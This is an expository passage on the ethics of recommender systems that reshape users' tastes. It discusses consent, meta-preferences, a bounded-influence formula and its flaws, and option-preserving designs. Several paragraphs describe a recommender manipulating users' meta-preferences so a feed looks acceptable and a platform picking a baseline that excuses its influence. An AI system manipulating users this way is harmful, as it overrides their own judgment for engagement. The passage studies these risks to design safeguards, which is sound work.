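They separate several attitudes that are easy to confuse. Someone can regard prank clips as a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose her taste for them. They use the term "conative preference" for a wish about what to like in future, such as the wish to like jazz. People also have preferences about how they change. A listener may want to come to like jazz by reading about it and going to concerts, but object to a service that slips a little more of it into her playlist each week, even though the resulting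 taste might be the same.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to predict that it will change a user's preferences should ask for consent first. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's content. A system could also show a user what it has inferred she likes, such as musicals from the 1970s, and ask whether this is right. If she says no, it could treat the clicks behind that inference as an anomaly.

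The requests for consent would have to be rare. An app that shows 400 videos a day can't ask about each one, and a single video hardly changes anyone. It would have to ask about a general direction, such as "more jazz over the coming months". This requires forecasts of taste change, which nobody has yet shown to be accurate for real users. People may also agree without reading, as they do with other requests for consent online.

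A more basic difficulty is that a recommender could influence meta-preferences too. If Ana sees enough videos about how harmless pranks are, she may stop wishing that she watched fewer prank videos, and the feed would then be fine by her new standards. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this risk and say that nobody knows how easy it would be to manipulate people this way. Changing Ana's meta-preferences would probably take longer than changing what she clicks on, but a platform has years to do it.

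### Limits on influence, and the case for growth

Kanwal and Tran therefore combine several safeguards. One is that a person should endorse how she has changed when she looks back on it. Another, bounded influence, limits how much the system may change her. The system could manufacture her endorsement, and bounded influence reduces its ability to do so.

To measure influence, they compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system with those she would have under some baseline. The distance between the two at step *t* is *d*(*t*). The system must keep *d*(*t*) below a fixed limit at every step, and its sum over all steps below a second limit.

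One objection is that such rules protect old tastes from growth that people would welcome. The formula makes this worse than Kanwal and Tran seem to intend. They describe the limit at each step as a limit on the speed of change, but *d*(*t*) measures how far apart the two sets of preferences are, however long they took to separate. With a limit of 0.2, a listener whose taste for jazz had grown by 0.3 over ten years would be over the limit, as would one whose taste the service had shifted by 0.3 in a week. Changes that last also use more of the total budget. A shift of 0.1 that lasts for 100 weeks uses 10 units, as much as a shift of 0.5 that lasts for 20. Limiting the change in *d*(*t*) from one step to the next would fit their stated aim better, since it would allow slow growth and prevent sudden shifts.

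Kanwal and Tran consider influence natural and unavoidable, and don't want to prevent all change. They leave the baseline open so that it can suit the setting. For a system that teaches, they suggest comparing its influence with that of a human tutor. If a good music teacher would also have led the listener to jazz, the service would use little of its budget by doing so. But people can still disagree about which baseline to use, and a platform could choose one that makes everything it does look normal.

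Another proposal, which Ashton and Franklin attribute to Farquhar and colleagues, lets a recommender change people's tastes but not use that change as a means to its goal. A music service could play jazz because the listener might enjoy it tonight, but not because jazz fans are easier to keep. Her tastes could still grow as a side effect. Ashton and Franklin find this unsatisfactory too, because the rule doesn't depend on whether the listener welcomes the change. It would stop the service from deliberately helping someone who had asked to learn to like jazz. They point out that refusing such help can leave people stuck with a preference they don't want, even if their feed isn't narrow.

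Some people argue that certain preferences deserve no protection. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. There is a good case for a service that helps a gambler lose interest in gambling, especially if he has asked for help. Without his request, the same reasoning would let a company decide which of its users' tastes need correcting, and the company would have an incentive to choose corrections that increase engagement. The case for intervening is therefore much stronger when it rests on something the person has said, or on a publicly agreed standard of harm, than when it rests on the platform's own opinion.

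Kanwal and Tran propose that when a system is unsure what a user wants, it should keep her options open instead of committing her to its best guess. The jazz listener could then try jazz for a month and go back to pop if she disliked it. This addresses the third condition for a trap, and nobody has to decide which of her selves is right. But some people want fewer options, like the bank clients in the Philippines who accepted the restrictive savings account. If Ana asked her video app in the morning to limit her options at night, keeping them all open would mean ignoring her request.
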